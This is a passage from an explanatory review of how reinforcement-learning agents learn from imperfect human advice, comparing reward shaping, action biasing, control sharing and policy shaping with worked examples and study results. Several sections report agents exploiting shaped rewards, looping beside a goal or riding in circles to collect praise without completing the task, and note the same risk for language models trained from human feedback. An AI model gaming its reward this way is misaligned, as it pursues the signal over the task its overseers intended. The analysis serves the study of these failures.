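All the label counts above assume that errors are independent. When they are, a learner can become more accurate than its teachers. *Human-in-the-loop Reinforcement Learning for Data Quality Monitoring in Particle Physics Experiments* (2024) trained a program to recognise when a detector was malfunctioning, using labels that were wrong at random 30% of the time. Over 2,000 successive cases, the program's accuracy rose above the labels' 70%.

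If an advisor is always right in nine states out of ten and always wrong in the tenth, their overall accuracy is 90%, but no number of labels will correct the tenth state. C in the formula should therefore be the advisor's accuracy in the state in question.

Cruz and colleagues found a similar pattern when they chose a teacher for their table-wiping robot. The candidates were simulated robots that had already learned the task. One had specialised in the shorter of two ways to clean the table and earned an average of 0.11 points per run during its training. Another had practised both ways and averaged slightly below zero. The specialist was the worse teacher because it had never visited some states and had no useful advice there. Its learners did only slightly better than learners without a teacher, while those taught by the robot that had practised both ways learned faster and earned more.

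General rules can produce systematic errors even when they sound sensible. *Human-Allied Relational Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gave an agent the advice "whenever you are on a ladder, go up" in a simple game without threats, and the agent's learning got significantly worse.

Several teachers can also share an error because their knowledge is out of date. In *The consensus paradox*, four expert teachers guided an agent in a grid where the goal moved. Giving more weight to the more confident teachers produced the most agreement but a success rate of 32.3%, lower than the 34.5% achieved by picking a teacher at random.

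An agent that stores advice can turn a random error into a systematic one by reusing it. Liang and Cruz (2026), in *Broad-Persistent Advising in Interactive Reinforcement Learning via Latent State Encoding*, built agents that remember advice and reuse it in similar situations. In a task with a simulated four-legged robot, the agents reused stored advice more than 100,000 times on average. They remained sensitive to mistakes when the advisor's accuracy fell from 100% to 90%, because they had no way to check whether stored advice was good. The agents average the five most similar memories, which reduces the effect of an isolated mistake but does not remove it.

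### Declared uncertainty is not an error rate

Advisors can also state how sure they are. In *Complex Model Transformations by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Human Guidance*, Dagenais and David (2025) measured how much such advice helps an agent on a 12-by-12 Frozen Lake grid, where a fifth of the squares are holes. The agent gets 1 point for reaching the goal and nothing otherwise, so its cumulative reward over 10,000 runs is the number of successful runs.

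Before training, an advisor rates some of the squares from −2 (harmful) to +2 (beneficial). Each rating has an uncertainty u, where 0 means complete certainty and 1 means no information. The program uses the ratings to adjust the agent's initial probabilities of moving into those squares, and the agent then learns from reward alone. A simulated advisor rated either every square or only the holes and the goal, which make up about 20% of the map. A human advisor, one of the two researchers, knew the whole map and rated 10% or 5% of it. The researchers set u themselves and averaged the results over 30 repetitions. Without advice, the agent's cumulative reward was 698.

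| Uncertainty (u) | Simulated advisor, 100% of states | Simulated advisor, 20% | Person, 10% | Person, 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 9,900 | 9,915 | 9,768 | 8,051 |
| 0.2 | 9,686 | 8,949 | 8,538 | 5,288 |
| 0.4 | 7,974 | 5,216 | 6,121 | 2,135 |
| 0.6 | 5,094 | 2,178 | 3,489 | 2,247 |
| 0.8 | 1,503 | 524 | 1,126 | 1,109 |

At full certainty, a person who rated about seven of the 144 squares raised the reward more than elevenfold, to 8,051. Sparse advice can evidently be very valuable when someone who knows the map chooses where to give it. An advisor who spoke at a random 5% of opportunities might easily miss the squares that matter. Sparse advice also lost its value faster than full advice as uncertainty grew. At u = 0.4, the person's ratings of 5% of the squares produced about a quarter of the reward that the simulated advisor's ratings of all of them did.

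One result, 524, is lower than the reward without advice, but it is weak evidence that uncertain advice does harm. Dagenais and David found no statistically significant difference between advised and unadvised agents at uncertainties of 0.6 and above. *Opinion-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Dagenais and David, 2024) reports an earlier version of the experiment, with the same map size and advice settings, in which the reward was 878 for this combination and 607 without advice.

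The uncertainty, u, controls how strongly a rating changes the agent's behaviour. At first, the agent picks each of its four moves with 25% probability. If the advisor rates one neighbouring square −2, the formulas reduce the probability of moving there to 0 at u = 0, 14% at u = 0.4 and 22% at u = 0.8. The simulated advisor's ratings were equally correct at every level of u, so the decline down the table measures what an agent loses by making too little use of good advice.

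A high error rate would have a different effect. If an advisor wrongly rated a safe square −2 with complete certainty, the same formulas would rule out moving there as firmly as they rule out moving into a hole. The agent would start with no chance of trying the square, so it could not discover the mistake. Before letting an advisor's stated certainty rule out actions, a designer should check how often the advisor is right when they say they are sure.

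## Choosing how advice enters the learning algorithm

At every step, an agent that learns from rewards picks an action and then updates its Q-values from the result. Advice can enter at either point. *Reward shaping* adds it to the reward, which changes what the agent learns. *Action biasing*, *control sharing* and *policy shaping* leave the reward alone and change which action the agent picks. The choice matters most when the advice is wrong, because a mistaken reward can affect the Q-values long after the advisor has left, while the other methods stop influencing the agent's choice of action directly once the advice is removed.

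All of these methods except policy shaping need the advice as a number. In the rules below, H(s, a) is the advisor's score for action a in state s, positive for "right" and negative for "wrong". The weight B sets how much the score counts.

### Reward shaping and the loop problem

With reward shaping, the agent learns from

R′(s, a) = R(s, a) + B × H(s, a)

instead of the task reward R. This treats praise as points. It assumes that the advisor's scores are on the same scale as the task reward, and that an agent which collects more praise is doing the task better.

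Suppose B is 1, all of the cleaning robot's Q-values are zero, and the advisor mistakenly gives 10 points for moving left from D2, away from the dock. With a learning rate of 0.5, the value of that move rises from 0 to 4.5. The next time the robot enters D2, the update uses 4.5 as the square's value and passes part of the error back to the square the robot came from. When the advisor stops giving advice, the reward for the move drops from 9 back to −1, and the robot needs several more visits to unlearn the error.

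Even correct praise can teach the wrong behaviour. Suppose the advisor gives 10 points for every move that brings the robot closer to the dock and says nothing about other moves. From D2, moving down into the dock earns 20 points and ends the run. Stepping left to C2 and then right again earns −1 and then 9, and the robot can repeat this forever. With γ = 0.9, the loop is worth

(−1 + 0.9 × 9) / (1 − 0.9²) ≈ 37.4

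so the robot learns to shuttle back and forth beside the dock without ever entering it.

The best-known real case is in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998), quoted in Klassen's 2016 lecture *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded an agent for riding towards a goal but did not punish it for riding away, and it rode in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. Griffith and colleagues had the same problem when feedback was infrequent or wrong. Their Pac-Man agent oscillated between two neighbouring squares until the ghost approached, and in Frogger they had to limit praise to a single point to prevent loops.

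These loops earn a net reward only if the advisor rewards steps forward more than they punish steps back. If the advisor also took away 10 points for every step left, the robot would lose points on each round trip. But people tend to praise more than they criticise, so a designer who adds their feedback to the reward should expect loops.

### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that never changes which policy is best. The designer gives each state a number Φ(s), called its potential, which is higher for more promising states and zero where the run ends. Each move from s to s′ then earns an extra reward of

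F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose the potential is 5 at C2 and 8 at D2. Moving right from C2 adds 0.9 × 8 − 5 = 2.2 points, and moving back adds 0.9 × 5 − 8 = −3.5. After discounting, the round trip totals 2.2 − 0.9 × 3.5 = −0.95, so the robot gains nothing by moving back and forth.

The same cancellation happens on every route. The robot gains each square's potential when it arrives and loses the same discounted amount when it leaves, so only the starting square's potential remains. Every route from a given square, including an endless loop, therefore receives the same total extra reward, −Φ(s). This lowers the Q-values of all actions in that square by the same amount, so their order doesn't change. Ng and colleagues also proved that no other form of added reward can guarantee this without further assumptions about the task.

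Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proves that an agent makes the same updates whether it uses potential-based shaping or instead starts with the potentials added to its initial Q-values. Advice given through the potentials therefore works as a first guess. A bad guess can slow learning, but the agent can correct it with experience.

Ordinary praise does not fit this form because people comment on actions rather than states, and their comments are irregular and sometimes wrong. A designer who wants the guarantee can ask the advisor to rate squares before training starts. The designer must then choose a potential for the squares the advisor skips. With a default of zero, an unrated square would look much worse than a neighbour rated 8, so the robot would treat the missing rating as criticism until it learned otherwise.

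The guarantee also does not cover learning speed. In tests on a humanoid robot, *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* found that potential-based shaping sped up learning only marginally. Its main advantage was that the results depended less on the size of the shaping reward, which makes it easier to set up.

### Action biasing and control sharing

With action biasing, the agent learns its Q-values from the task reward alone. The advice counts only when it chooses an action:

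choose the action with the highest Q(s, a) + B × H(s, a)

Wrong advice can lead the agent to try a bad action, and that action's Q-value then records the bad result. How often this happens depends on the size of the bias. Once the robot has learned its room, moving right from C2 is worth 8 and moving up is worth about 4.6. Mistaken praise that adds 3 points to "up" doesn't change the robot's choice, but praise that adds 4 sends it on a detour. The method therefore assumes that the designer can express the strength of the advice in points of task reward.

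Control sharing avoids that conversion by letting either the advisor or the agent decide:

with probability min(B, 1), take the action with the highest H(s, a); otherwise, choose as usual

Only the order of the advisor's scores matters, so doubling them all has no effect. But the agent ignores everything it has learned whenever the advisor is in control. If the advisor's scores favour moving down from C2 and B is 0.3, the robot falls down the stairwell on at least 30% of its visits to that square, even after it has learned that the move loses 100 points. With action biasing, the same mistake would affect a robot that had learned the room only if the bias were more than 108 points.

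In both methods, advice loses influence when the advisor is silent. In the version that Griffith and colleagues tested, B rises by a fixed amount each time the agent receives a label for an action and shrinks at every other step. B therefore measures how recently and how often the advisor has commented, and it has little to do with how often the advisor is right.

Knox and Stone compared these rules on mountain car and on cart pole, a task in which the agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright. The advice came from models of real trainers' feedback. Action biasing and control sharing did best on both tasks. Reward shaping beat an unaided agent on mountain car but made no significant difference on cart pole, even at its best setting. Another rule, *Q augmentation*, adds the advisor's score to the Q-value both when the agent chooses an action and when it learns. Its results fell between those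 of reward shaping and the two best rules. Knox and Stone concluded that advice works better the more directly it affects the choice of action and the less it interferes with learning. But the cart-pole trainer was one of the researchers, so these tests provide little evidence about advisors who are often wrong.

### Policy shaping with Advise

Someone still has to decide how many points a "right" is worth, but people do not seem to think of their feedback as points. *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* tested this in two experiments in which people trained a virtual animal. A model in which teachers comment on actions fitted their feedback better than one in which teachers expect the learner to maximise its rewards. According to *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the central theoretical contribution of this line of research is the recognition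 that human feedback differs from a task reward.

Griffith and colleagues' algorithm, Advise, treats each label as evidence about which action is best. It assumes that every label is correct with probability C, independently of the others. Suppose an action has received r "right" labels and w "wrong" ones. If the action is a good one, the probability of those labels is proportional to Cʳ(1 − C)ʷ. If it is not, the probability is proportional to (1 − C)ʳCʷ. Starting from even odds, Bayes' rule gives

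P(action is good) = C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

where Δ = r − w, the number of "right" labels minus the number of "wrong" ones. At C = 0.8, three "right" labels and one "wrong" give Δ = 2 and a probability of 94%, the same as two "right" labels and no "wrong" ones.

Advise then adds the assumption that only one action in each state is best. A "right" for one action now also counts against all the others. The probability that action a is the best one is proportional to

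C^Δ(a) × (1 − C)^(sum of Δ over the other actions)

Dividing by a factor that is the same for every action simplifies this to

π_F(a) ∝ (C / (1 − C))^Δ(a)

where π_F is the policy that the feedback alone would recommend. Each net "right" therefore multiplies an action's odds against any other action by C/(1 − C). That factor is 4 for an advisor with 80% accuracy and 1.22 for one with 55%. At 50% it is 1, so the labels have no effect. Below 50% it is less than 1, so the agent treats praise as a reason to avoid the action.

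The agent also needs a policy of its own, π_R, in the form of probabilities. Griffith and colleagues used Bayesian Q-learning, which stores a range of plausible values for each Q-value instead of a single number. The agent draws many samples from these ranges and counts how often each action comes out on top. Advise multiplies the two policies,

π(a) ∝ π_R(a) × π_F(a)

and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Multiplication is the correct way to combine two sources of evidence if their errors are independent.

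Suppose an agent with two possible actions gives action 1 a 70% chance of being best. It then receives one "wrong" label for action 1 and one "right" label for action 2.

| | Action 1 | Action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's own probability | 70% | 30% |
| "Right" minus "wrong" labels (Δ) | −1 | +1 |
| Weight of the labels at C = 0.8 | 0.25 | 4 |
| **Combined probability at C = 0.8** | **13%** | **87%** |
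| Weight of the labels at C = 0.55 | 0.82 | 1.22 |
| **Combined probability at C = 0.55** | **61%** | **39%** |

If the advisor is 80% accurate, the two labels switch the agent's choice to action 2. At 55% accuracy, they raise the probability of action 2 only from 30% to 39%, so the agent keeps its own choice.

A wrong label does limited damage under this rule, because one correct label for the same action cancels it. An action with no labels has a Δ of zero and a weight of 1, and if the advisor never comments on a state, the agent follows its own policy there. The designer has to supply an estimate of C, but does not have to set a number of points or a rate at which the advice fades.

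### The founding experiment

Griffith and colleagues tested Advise against the other three methods in 2013. Their Pac-Man board had 25 squares, two food pellets and one ghost, and their Frogger board had 16 squares, two cars and two water hazards. A win added 500 points, a loss subtracted 500, and each step subtracted 1. A simulated advisor gave "right" and "wrong" labels at four combinations of availability and accuracy. They averaged the results over 500 runs of 300 episodes each, where an episode is one complete game.

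The table shows how much reward the agents collected over the 300 episodes. A score of 0 matches an agent that learned alone, and a score of 1 is the maximum possible. Each cell lists the Pac-Man score first, then the Frogger score.

| | Ideal (L = 1, C = 1) | Reduced consistency (L = 1, C = 0.55) | Reduced frequency (L = 0.1, C = 1) | Moderate (L = 0.5, C = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advise | 0.77 / 0.45 | −0.01 / 0.02 | 0.21 / 0.16 | 0.13 / 0.22 |
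| Action biasing | 0.58 / 0.16 | −0.33 / 0.05 | 0.16 / 0.04 | 0.25 / 0.09 |
| Control sharing | 0.34 / 0.07 | −2.87 / −0.32 | 0.01 / 0.02 | −0.18 / 0.01 |
| Reward shaping | 0.54 / 0.11 | −0.47 / 0.00 | 0.14 / 0.03 | 0.17 / 0.05 |

The original table swaps the L and C values of the two reduced conditions. Its column names are right, because the paper's text describes the worst result, −2.87, as a case of reduced consistency.

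When labels were only 55% accurate, Advise learned almost nothing from the advisor, but its performance barely suffered. Control sharing did very badly in Pac-Man because the agent kept following labels that were barely better than chance, and one wrong move could lose it 500 points. A single label was enough to raise B to 1, which gave the advisor control, and B had little time to fall because the advisor commented on every move.

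In the moderate Pac-Man condition, however, action biasing outperformed Advise, scoring 0.25 to Advise's 0.13. Griffith and colleagues suggest that action biasing gave the advice more weight than its accuracy justified, but that feedback was frequent enough for the extra weight to push the agent towards the goal without causing loops. Advise also learned faster in this condition when the researchers set its estimate of C too high.

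The comparison favours Advise because it was given the true value of C in every condition, while the other methods kept settings that the researchers had tuned for perfect advice. To test how much this mattered, the researchers tried larger values of praise for action biasing. In Pac-Man, praise of 1,000 points helped the agent when the advice was moderate but did serious harm at 55% accuracy, where the best value was zero. A designer who uses action biasing therefore also needs to know the advisor's accuracy, but has no formula for converting it into points.

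The right settings also depend on the size of the task. In a larger Frogger game with 33,360 states and moderate advice, Advise still learned faster than an unaided agent. The other three methods made almost no difference, because the researchers had chosen a fading rate that suited the small board.

*Learning Shaping Strategies in Human-in-the-loop Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2018) later compared action biasing, control sharing, reward shaping and Q augmentation on cart pole. When the advisor gave advice on only 1% of steps but was right 80% of the time, agents using any of the four methods learned faster than an unaided agent. When the advisor gave advice on every step but was right half the time, the agent using control sharing never settled on a policy, and the other three did far worse than the unaided agent.

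Yu and colleagues concluded that frequent errors hurt action biasing and control sharing more than they hurt the methods that change rewards or values. But in Griffith and colleagues' Pac-Man test, reward shaping did slightly worse than action biasing when advice was 55% accurate, so the ranking seems to depend on the task and the settings. Yu and colleagues built an agent that switches between the four methods, favouring whichever has recently earned the most task reward. With ten volunteers as advisors, it beat each individual method in Pac-Man.

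### Where the assumptions break down

Advise assumes that each state has only one good action, but many tasks have states with several. When this happened in their games, Griffith and colleagues took 10 points off all but one of the good actions so that the assumption held. A designer cannot do this to a real task. If two routes are equally good and an advisor approves of both, Advise counts each approval as evidence against the other route.

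The assumption of independent errors can do more harm. Under Advise, ten "right" labels at C = 0.8 multiply an action's odds by 4¹⁰, or about a million, even if they all come from the same misunderstanding. In *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, Cederborg, Grover and colleagues (2015) acknowledge that a person who misjudges an action once may well misjudge it again.

Their study tested policy shaping with 26 volunteers, who watched videos of Pac-Man and labelled the moves. The game paused after each move to give them time to respond. The researchers set C to 0.7 and used the formula that treats each action separately, so approving one move did not count against the others. In the two-action example, this formula would raise action 2 to 63% at C = 0.8, compared with 87% under the assumption of a single best action.

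| Source of labels | Average score, first board | Average score, second board |
|---|---|---|
| None | 426 | 354 |
| Simulated advisor | 444 | 372 |
| Volunteers | 462 | 413 |

The volunteers taught better than the simulated advisor, even though the advisor had learned a policy that always won. The advisor labelled any departure from that policy "wrong", including moves that would have won the game another way, while the volunteers approved of several good strategies. Testing with a simulated advisor built from a single solution can therefore underestimate how useful real advice would be.

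The volunteers gave no label on 30% of moves. Advise ignores silence, but Cederborg and colleagues found that agents learned better if they treated it as approval, even when the researchers had told people that the agent would take silence to mean it could have done better. The videos may explain part of this, because they showed much better play than random moves, and labelling every move "right" also worked better than labelling every move "wrong". Silence would be a poor sign of approval if the agent were a beginner or the advisor might have left the room.

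Telling people what silence meant could also make their advice worse. When the researchers told them that the agent would treat silence as approval, average scores fell to 447 and 371, about the same as with the simulated advisor.

### Larger tasks and other sources of advice

Advise keeps a separate count of labels for each action in each state. This works on a board with a few thousand states, but a robot arm may never be in exactly the same position twice, so most counts would stay at zero. Wei, Kessler Faulkner and Thomaz, in *Policy Shaping in Continuous State Spaces*, replaced the table with a neural network that predicts whether an action is good and can apply a label to similar states. If y is the network's probability that an action is good, its penalty after a "right" label is

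−ln[ yC + (1 − y)(1 − C) ]

At C = 0.8, the penalty cannot exceed 1.6, even if the network gave the action a 100% probability of being bad. The usual training rule treats every label as true, so its penalty has no upper limit and a single wrong label can change the network much more.

Wei and colleagues tested this on a simulated robot arm with five actions and a simulated advisor. They averaged the results over 100 randomly chosen settings, because a designer who relies on real people can rarely tune an algorithm first. With perfect labels, the agent collected 16% more reward than an unaided one. At 75% accuracy it collected 4% more, and at 60% it collected 2% less, but neither difference was statistically significant. With a competing method that treats feedback as a score, the agent collected 6% less at 60% accuracy, which was significant.

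Advise can also combine labels from several advisors. Because it multiplies odds, the agent can add up the labels after weighting each one by the logarithm of C/(1 − C), where C is the advisor's accuracy. The weight is about 2.2 for an advisor with 90% accuracy, 0.4 for one with 60% and −0.8 for one with 30%. *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, 2025) extended Advise to several trainers and estimated the accuracy of each one during training.

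They tested the method with simulated trainers of mixed quality on a simulator of type 1 diabetes, in which the agent chooses insulin doses. For one virtual adult, feedback on randomly chosen actions raised the time that blood glucose spent in the healthy range from 61% to 80%. Asking for feedback on the actions the agent was least sure of raised it to 89%. The method stores its Q-values in a table, so it does not yet extend learning from several advisors to the larger tasks that neural networks can handle.

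Other researchers have changed the form or the source of the advice. *Guiding Reinforcement Learning Exploration Using Natural Language* (Harrison, Ehsan and Riedl, 2018) uses natural language to apply advice to Frogger maps the agent had not seen. Its agent did better than both an unaided agent and ordinary policy shaping. *Guiding Reinforcement Learning Using Uncertainty-Aware Large Language Models* (Shoaeinaeini and Harrison, 2024) replaces the person with a language model. The program runs the model several times on the same question and gives its advice less influence when the answers vary.

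Policy shaping can also steer an agent after training has finished. Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, applied it to agents that had learned to score points in text-based adventure games, often by harming other characters. Classifiers that were about 89% accurate on average judged whether each available action involved killing, deception or other harms. The program then took a weighted average of the two policies instead of multiplying them:

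π(a) = (1 − α) × π_agent(a) + α × π_classifier(a)

Here α is the weight of the classifiers, not a learning rate. Averaging the policies gives the advice less power to veto an action than multiplying them does. Suppose an agent gives a harmful action a 90% probability and the classifier's policy gives it 1%. With α = 0.5, averaging still gives the action a probability of about 46%, while multiplying and renormalizing would give it about 8% if there are only two actions.

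The steered agents did less harm but earned fewer points. Without steering, the agents killed 62% more often than a player who chose at random. Steering against killing reduced killing to about the random player's level at α = 0.5 and to half that level at α = 1. Averaged across all the harms Mujtaba and colleagues tested, the game score fell from 29.7 to 15.6 at α = 0.5 and to 11.9 at α = 1, about what the random player earned.

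*Meta-Learned Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) applies reward shaping to language models. It trains a small network to add shaping rewards while the model learns from human feedback, and constrains the network to approximate a potential-based form to keep the best policy unchanged. Ng and colleagues' guarantee covers only the exact form, so designers who use an approximation still have to check whether the model has learned to collect the shaping reward at the expense of the task.

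## Deciding how far to trust advice and when to discard it

An agent that weighs advice needs a number for how much each piece should count. In Advise, which treats labels as evidence, that number is the designer's estimate of the advisor's accuracy. The estimate will usually be somewhat wrong, and it can go out of date as the advisor gets tired or learns more about the task.

### When the estimate of accuracy is wrong

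Griffith and colleagues tested Advise with a simulated advisor who commented on half of the agent's moves and was right 80% of the time. When they set the estimate of C, the advisor's accuracy, to 0.55, the agent learned about as slowly as one without an advisor, because each comment had very little influence. The agent learned faster when the estimate was set to the true value of 0.8. An estimate of 1.0 sped up learning even more in both Pac-Man and Frogger.

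At 1.0, the agent always picks the action with the best balance of "right" and "wrong" labels and uses its own experience only to break ties. This did little harm on small boards with frequent labels, where the balance soon favoured the correct action.

Overestimating the advisor's accuracy, C, is much riskier when labels are rare. If the advisor mistakenly praises a bad action in a state that has no other labels, the agent will repeat that action until "wrong" labels cancel the praise. With an advisor who is 80% accurate, this takes about three visits on average if they comment on half of the moves, but about 170 if they comment on 1% of them. If the action is a step into the stairwell, the robot falls every time. Griffith and colleagues recommend the closest overestimate of C that the designer can find, but they also warn that overestimates can lead to a poor policy when feedback is very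 infrequent.

The results in *Learning to Trust* (Asmar and Kochenderfer, 2025) favour underestimates. The paper describes an advisor by a number λ, where the advisor recommends each action with probability proportional to e^(λQ) and Q is the action's long-run value. If three actions are worth 5, 4 and 3, an advisor with λ = 0 picks at random, one with λ = 1 recommends the best action 67% of the time, and one with λ = 5 almost always recommends it.

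In RockSample, a task in which an agent collects rock samples and then leaves the map, the agent scored 21.6 without advice. With a weak advisor (λ = 1), an agent that had the correct λ scored 23.6, but one that assumed λ = 5 scored 15.0. With a strong advisor (λ = 5), wrongly assuming λ = 1 lowered the score only from 27.9 to 26.9.

The two studies probably differ because their agents started with different amounts of knowledge. Griffith and colleagues' agents knew nothing at first, so even overrated advice was better than their own guesses. Asmar and Kochenderfer's agents had a good plan before any advice arrived, and bad advice made them deviate from it. A designer who is unsure of C can therefore use a high estimate early in training if advice is frequent and mistakes do little harm, but should lower it as the agent improves.

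Another simple protection is to ignore a fixed share of the advice, as the less obedient learners tested by Cruz and colleagues did. This limits the damage from a poor advisor, but it throws away good and bad advice at the same rate.

### Storing advice

Most of the agents described so far use action advice once and then forget it, so the advisor has to repeat it whenever the agent returns to the same state. An agent that stores the advice needs it only once, but the advisor may never get a chance to correct a mistake.

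Stored praise can also prolong the loops that reward shaping causes. These loops normally stop earning reward when the advisor stops praising the agent, but an agent that replays stored praise can keep rewarding itself indefinitely.

Bignold and colleagues point out that an agent could only identify all the wrong advice if it already had a full solution to the task. Their agents instead rely less and less on all stored advice, using a method called *probabilistic policy reuse*. On each move, the agent chooses an action as follows:

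1. If the advisor recommends an action now, the agent takes it and stores the recommendation.
2. If the advisor is silent but the agent has stored advice for this state, it follows that advice with a probability of 80%.
3. In all other cases, the agent acts on its own Q-values, with an occasional random move.

The 80% probability of using stored advice falls by 5% after each episode. If this means five percentage points, the agent stops using stored advice after 16 episodes. If it means 5% of the current value, the probability is still 35% after 16 episodes and 6% after 50.

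The schedule determines how much damage one piece of wrong advice can do. Suppose the advisor once told the cleaning robot to go down from C2, and the robot passes through C2 once per episode. It will follow the stored advice and fall about 7 more times under the first schedule and about 16 more times under the second. An agent that always obeys stored advice would fall in every episode. Correct advice loses influence just as quickly, but by then the agent has followed it often enough for its Q-values to favour the same action.

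### What stored advice did in mountain car

Bignold and colleagues compared policy reuse with strict obedience in the mountain-car task. Both agents stored action advice from a simulated advisor whose accuracy (94.9%) and availability (47.3%) matched those measured in the trial with students. At first, both did much better than an agent without advice. The obedient agent then got worse as it accumulated wrong advice, until the car could no longer build up enough speed to leave the valley. The policy-reuse agent stayed ahead of both the obedient agent and the unaided one.

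A few errors were enough to cause this. The program divided the task into 400 states, and the agent with policy reuse received advice on about 255 of them. At 94.9% accuracy, about 13 of those recommendations would be wrong.

The researchers also compared agents that stored advice with agents that used it once. "Optimistic" advisors were always right and available, "realistic" ones were right and available at the rates measured in the students, and "pessimistic" ones at half those rates. The table shows the average number of times the advisor gave advice in each experiment.

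| Advisor | Advice used once | Advice stored | Effect of storing advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluative, optimistic | 58,355 | 668 | Slightly slower learning |
| Evaluative, realistic | 486,503 | 117 | Better |
| Evaluative, pessimistic | 500,499 | 47 | Neither agent solved the task |
| Action advice, optimistic | 54,083 | 253 | About the same |
| Action advice, realistic | 134,590 | 255 | Much faster learning |
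| Action advice, pessimistic | 193,170 | 63 | Worse |

When agents used advice only once, the worst advisors gave the most advice, because their agents learned slowly and took more steps, which created more opportunities to advise them.

The agent that stored realistic evaluative feedback learned faster than an unaided agent, even though only 48.5% of its labels were correct. Bignold and colleagues attribute this to its ability to disregard bad advice over time. That explains why the labels did no lasting harm, but not why they helped, since labels with that accuracy contain almost no information. The extra rewards may have sped up learning by changing how the agent explored. A comparison with random labels would show whether the content of the labels mattered.

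The pessimistic action advisor was right 47% of the time. With three possible actions and evenly spread errors, the best action would be recommended most often if the agent collected many recommendations. But the agent stored the first recommendation for each state and never asked again, so it kept the wrong action in more than half of the states with advice.

A designer could avoid this by storing several answers per state. If errors are independent, asking a realistic advisor three times and keeping the majority answer would reduce the share of wrong stored advice from 5% to less than 1%. For 255 states, this would take 765 pieces of advice, far fewer than the 134,590 that the advisor gave when the agent stored nothing.

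### Advice in the form of rules

An advisor can save even more effort by stating a rule that covers many states, such as "if there is an obstacle on the left, turn right". Bignold and colleagues organised such rules with a method called ripple-down rules. When the advisor disagrees with an action that an earlier rule recommends, the program shows them the current state next to the state that prompted that rule. The advisor names a relevant difference, and the program adds the new rule as an exception to the old one. The advisor does not need to know how the other rules fit together.

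In mountain car, two rules, one for each direction of travel, replaced 254 separate recommendations. In a simulated driving task, two rules replaced 232. In both tasks, the agents performed about as well with rules as with separate recommendations. However, the study did not measure how long people take to write a rule, and writing a good one may take more thought than pressing a key.

Rules also change how mistakes are distributed. Suppose each piece of advice has a 5% chance of being wrong. Among 254 separate recommendations, about 13 will be wrong, each affecting one state. If two rules each cover half of the states, there is a 10% chance that at least one is wrong, which gives the agent bad advice in at least half of the states. The expected share of states with wrong advice is 5% in both cases, but a wrong rule leaves the agent far fewer correctly advised states from which to recover.

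The agent can also generalise advice without asking for a rule. Cruz, Bignold and colleagues (2022), in *Broad-persistent Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning Scenarios*, grouped similar states into clusters and applied each piece of stored advice to a whole cluster. This makes storing advice practical for a robot that relies on camera images, since it may never see exactly the same image twice. But advice that is correct for one state may be wrong for another in the same cluster.

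### Climbing down in order to climb up

A rule can favour the right action and still lead an agent to learn the wrong behaviour. The ladder rule in *Human-Allied Relational Reinforcement Learning* slowed learning in this way. The game was a version of Atari's Kangaroo without enemies, in which the player has to climb several ladders to reach a baby kangaroo at the top. The rule raised the Q-value of going up on a ladder, and the agent began climbing down ladders to climb up them again.

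The paper's formula for adding advice shows how this can happen. It raises the value of the advised action until it exceeds the value of every other action in that state by at least a small margin, δ. Suppose the agent is on a ladder and climbing down a step takes it to another state where the rule applies. If U is the value of going up, going down is worth γU, so the formula requires

U = γU + δ, or U = δ / (1 − γ)

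With γ = 0.9, going up is worth 10δ even if the ladder leads nowhere. At the top, stepping back onto the ladder is worth 9δ. The agent will prefer stepping back to walking towards the baby until it learns that the baby is worth more. This loop resembles those that praise causes in reward shaping, but here the designer changed the values instead of the rewards.

The size of the harm is uncertain. The paper also checked how many of three near-optimal rules, written by the language model GPT-5, each agent had learned. Agents with the ladder rule alone learned all three, as did agents without advice. Only agents with both the ladder rule and a shaped reward missed one. It is safer to let such a rule influence which action the agent tries, as policy reuse does, while the Q-values record only what actually happened.

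Rules work better when the advisor states exactly when they apply. In a simplified version of Seaquest, a submarine game, the advisor told the agent to move up and gave low oxygen as the reason. The agent could then apply the advice whenever oxygen was low, whatever else was on the screen. Agents that received such reasons learned 75% of the reference rules, compared with 44% for agents that received only the recommended actions and 21% for agents without advice.

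### Learning how far to trust an advisor

An agent can adjust its trust to the quality of the advice, whereas a schedule reduces every advisor's influence at the same rate. Asmar and Kochenderfer's agent starts with five possible values of λ, from 0 (random advice) to 10 (almost perfect advice), and uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of each value after every recommendation.

In the example with actions worth 5, 4 and 3, recommending the best action triples the odds that the advisor has λ = 5 rather than guessing at random. Recommending the worst action divides those odds by about 7,400, because an advisor with λ = 5 would almost never do so. Recommending the worst action once therefore cancels about eight recommendations of the best action, while recommending the second-best action once cancels only three or four.

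The table shows average scores in RockSample and in Tag, where the agent has to catch an opponent. Higher scores are better, so negative scores in Tag are better the closer they are to zero.

| | Weak advisor (λ = 1) | Medium advisor (λ = 2) | Strong advisor (λ = 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tag, no advice | −10.7 | −10.7 | −10.7 |
| Tag, always follows advice | −13.7 | −7.7 | −3.3 |
| Tag, learns λ | −8.0 | −5.0 | −2.8 |
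| RockSample, no advice | 21.6 | 21.6 | 21.6 |
| RockSample, always follows advice | 12.4 | 21.1 | 27.6 |
| RockSample, learns λ | 23.6 | 26.3 | 27.8 |

The agent that learned λ did about as well as one that had the true value from the start. It also benefited from the weak advisor, whose advice did harm when the agent simply followed it.

To notice when an advisor gets worse, for example through fatigue or changing conditions, the agent can assume that λ has a small chance of changing at every step. Its estimate of λ then drifts back towards uncertainty when the advisor is silent. Assuming a 5% chance of change per step lowered scores only slightly, by at most 0.3 points, in these tests, where the advisor's quality was constant.

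### Judging the advisor by the agent's own estimates

Bayesian trust worked well here partly because the program had calculated the value of every action before any advice arrived. An agent that is still learning has only estimates of these values, its Q-values. If it judges advice by Q-values that are wrong, it can distrust a good advisor and then have less help in correcting them.

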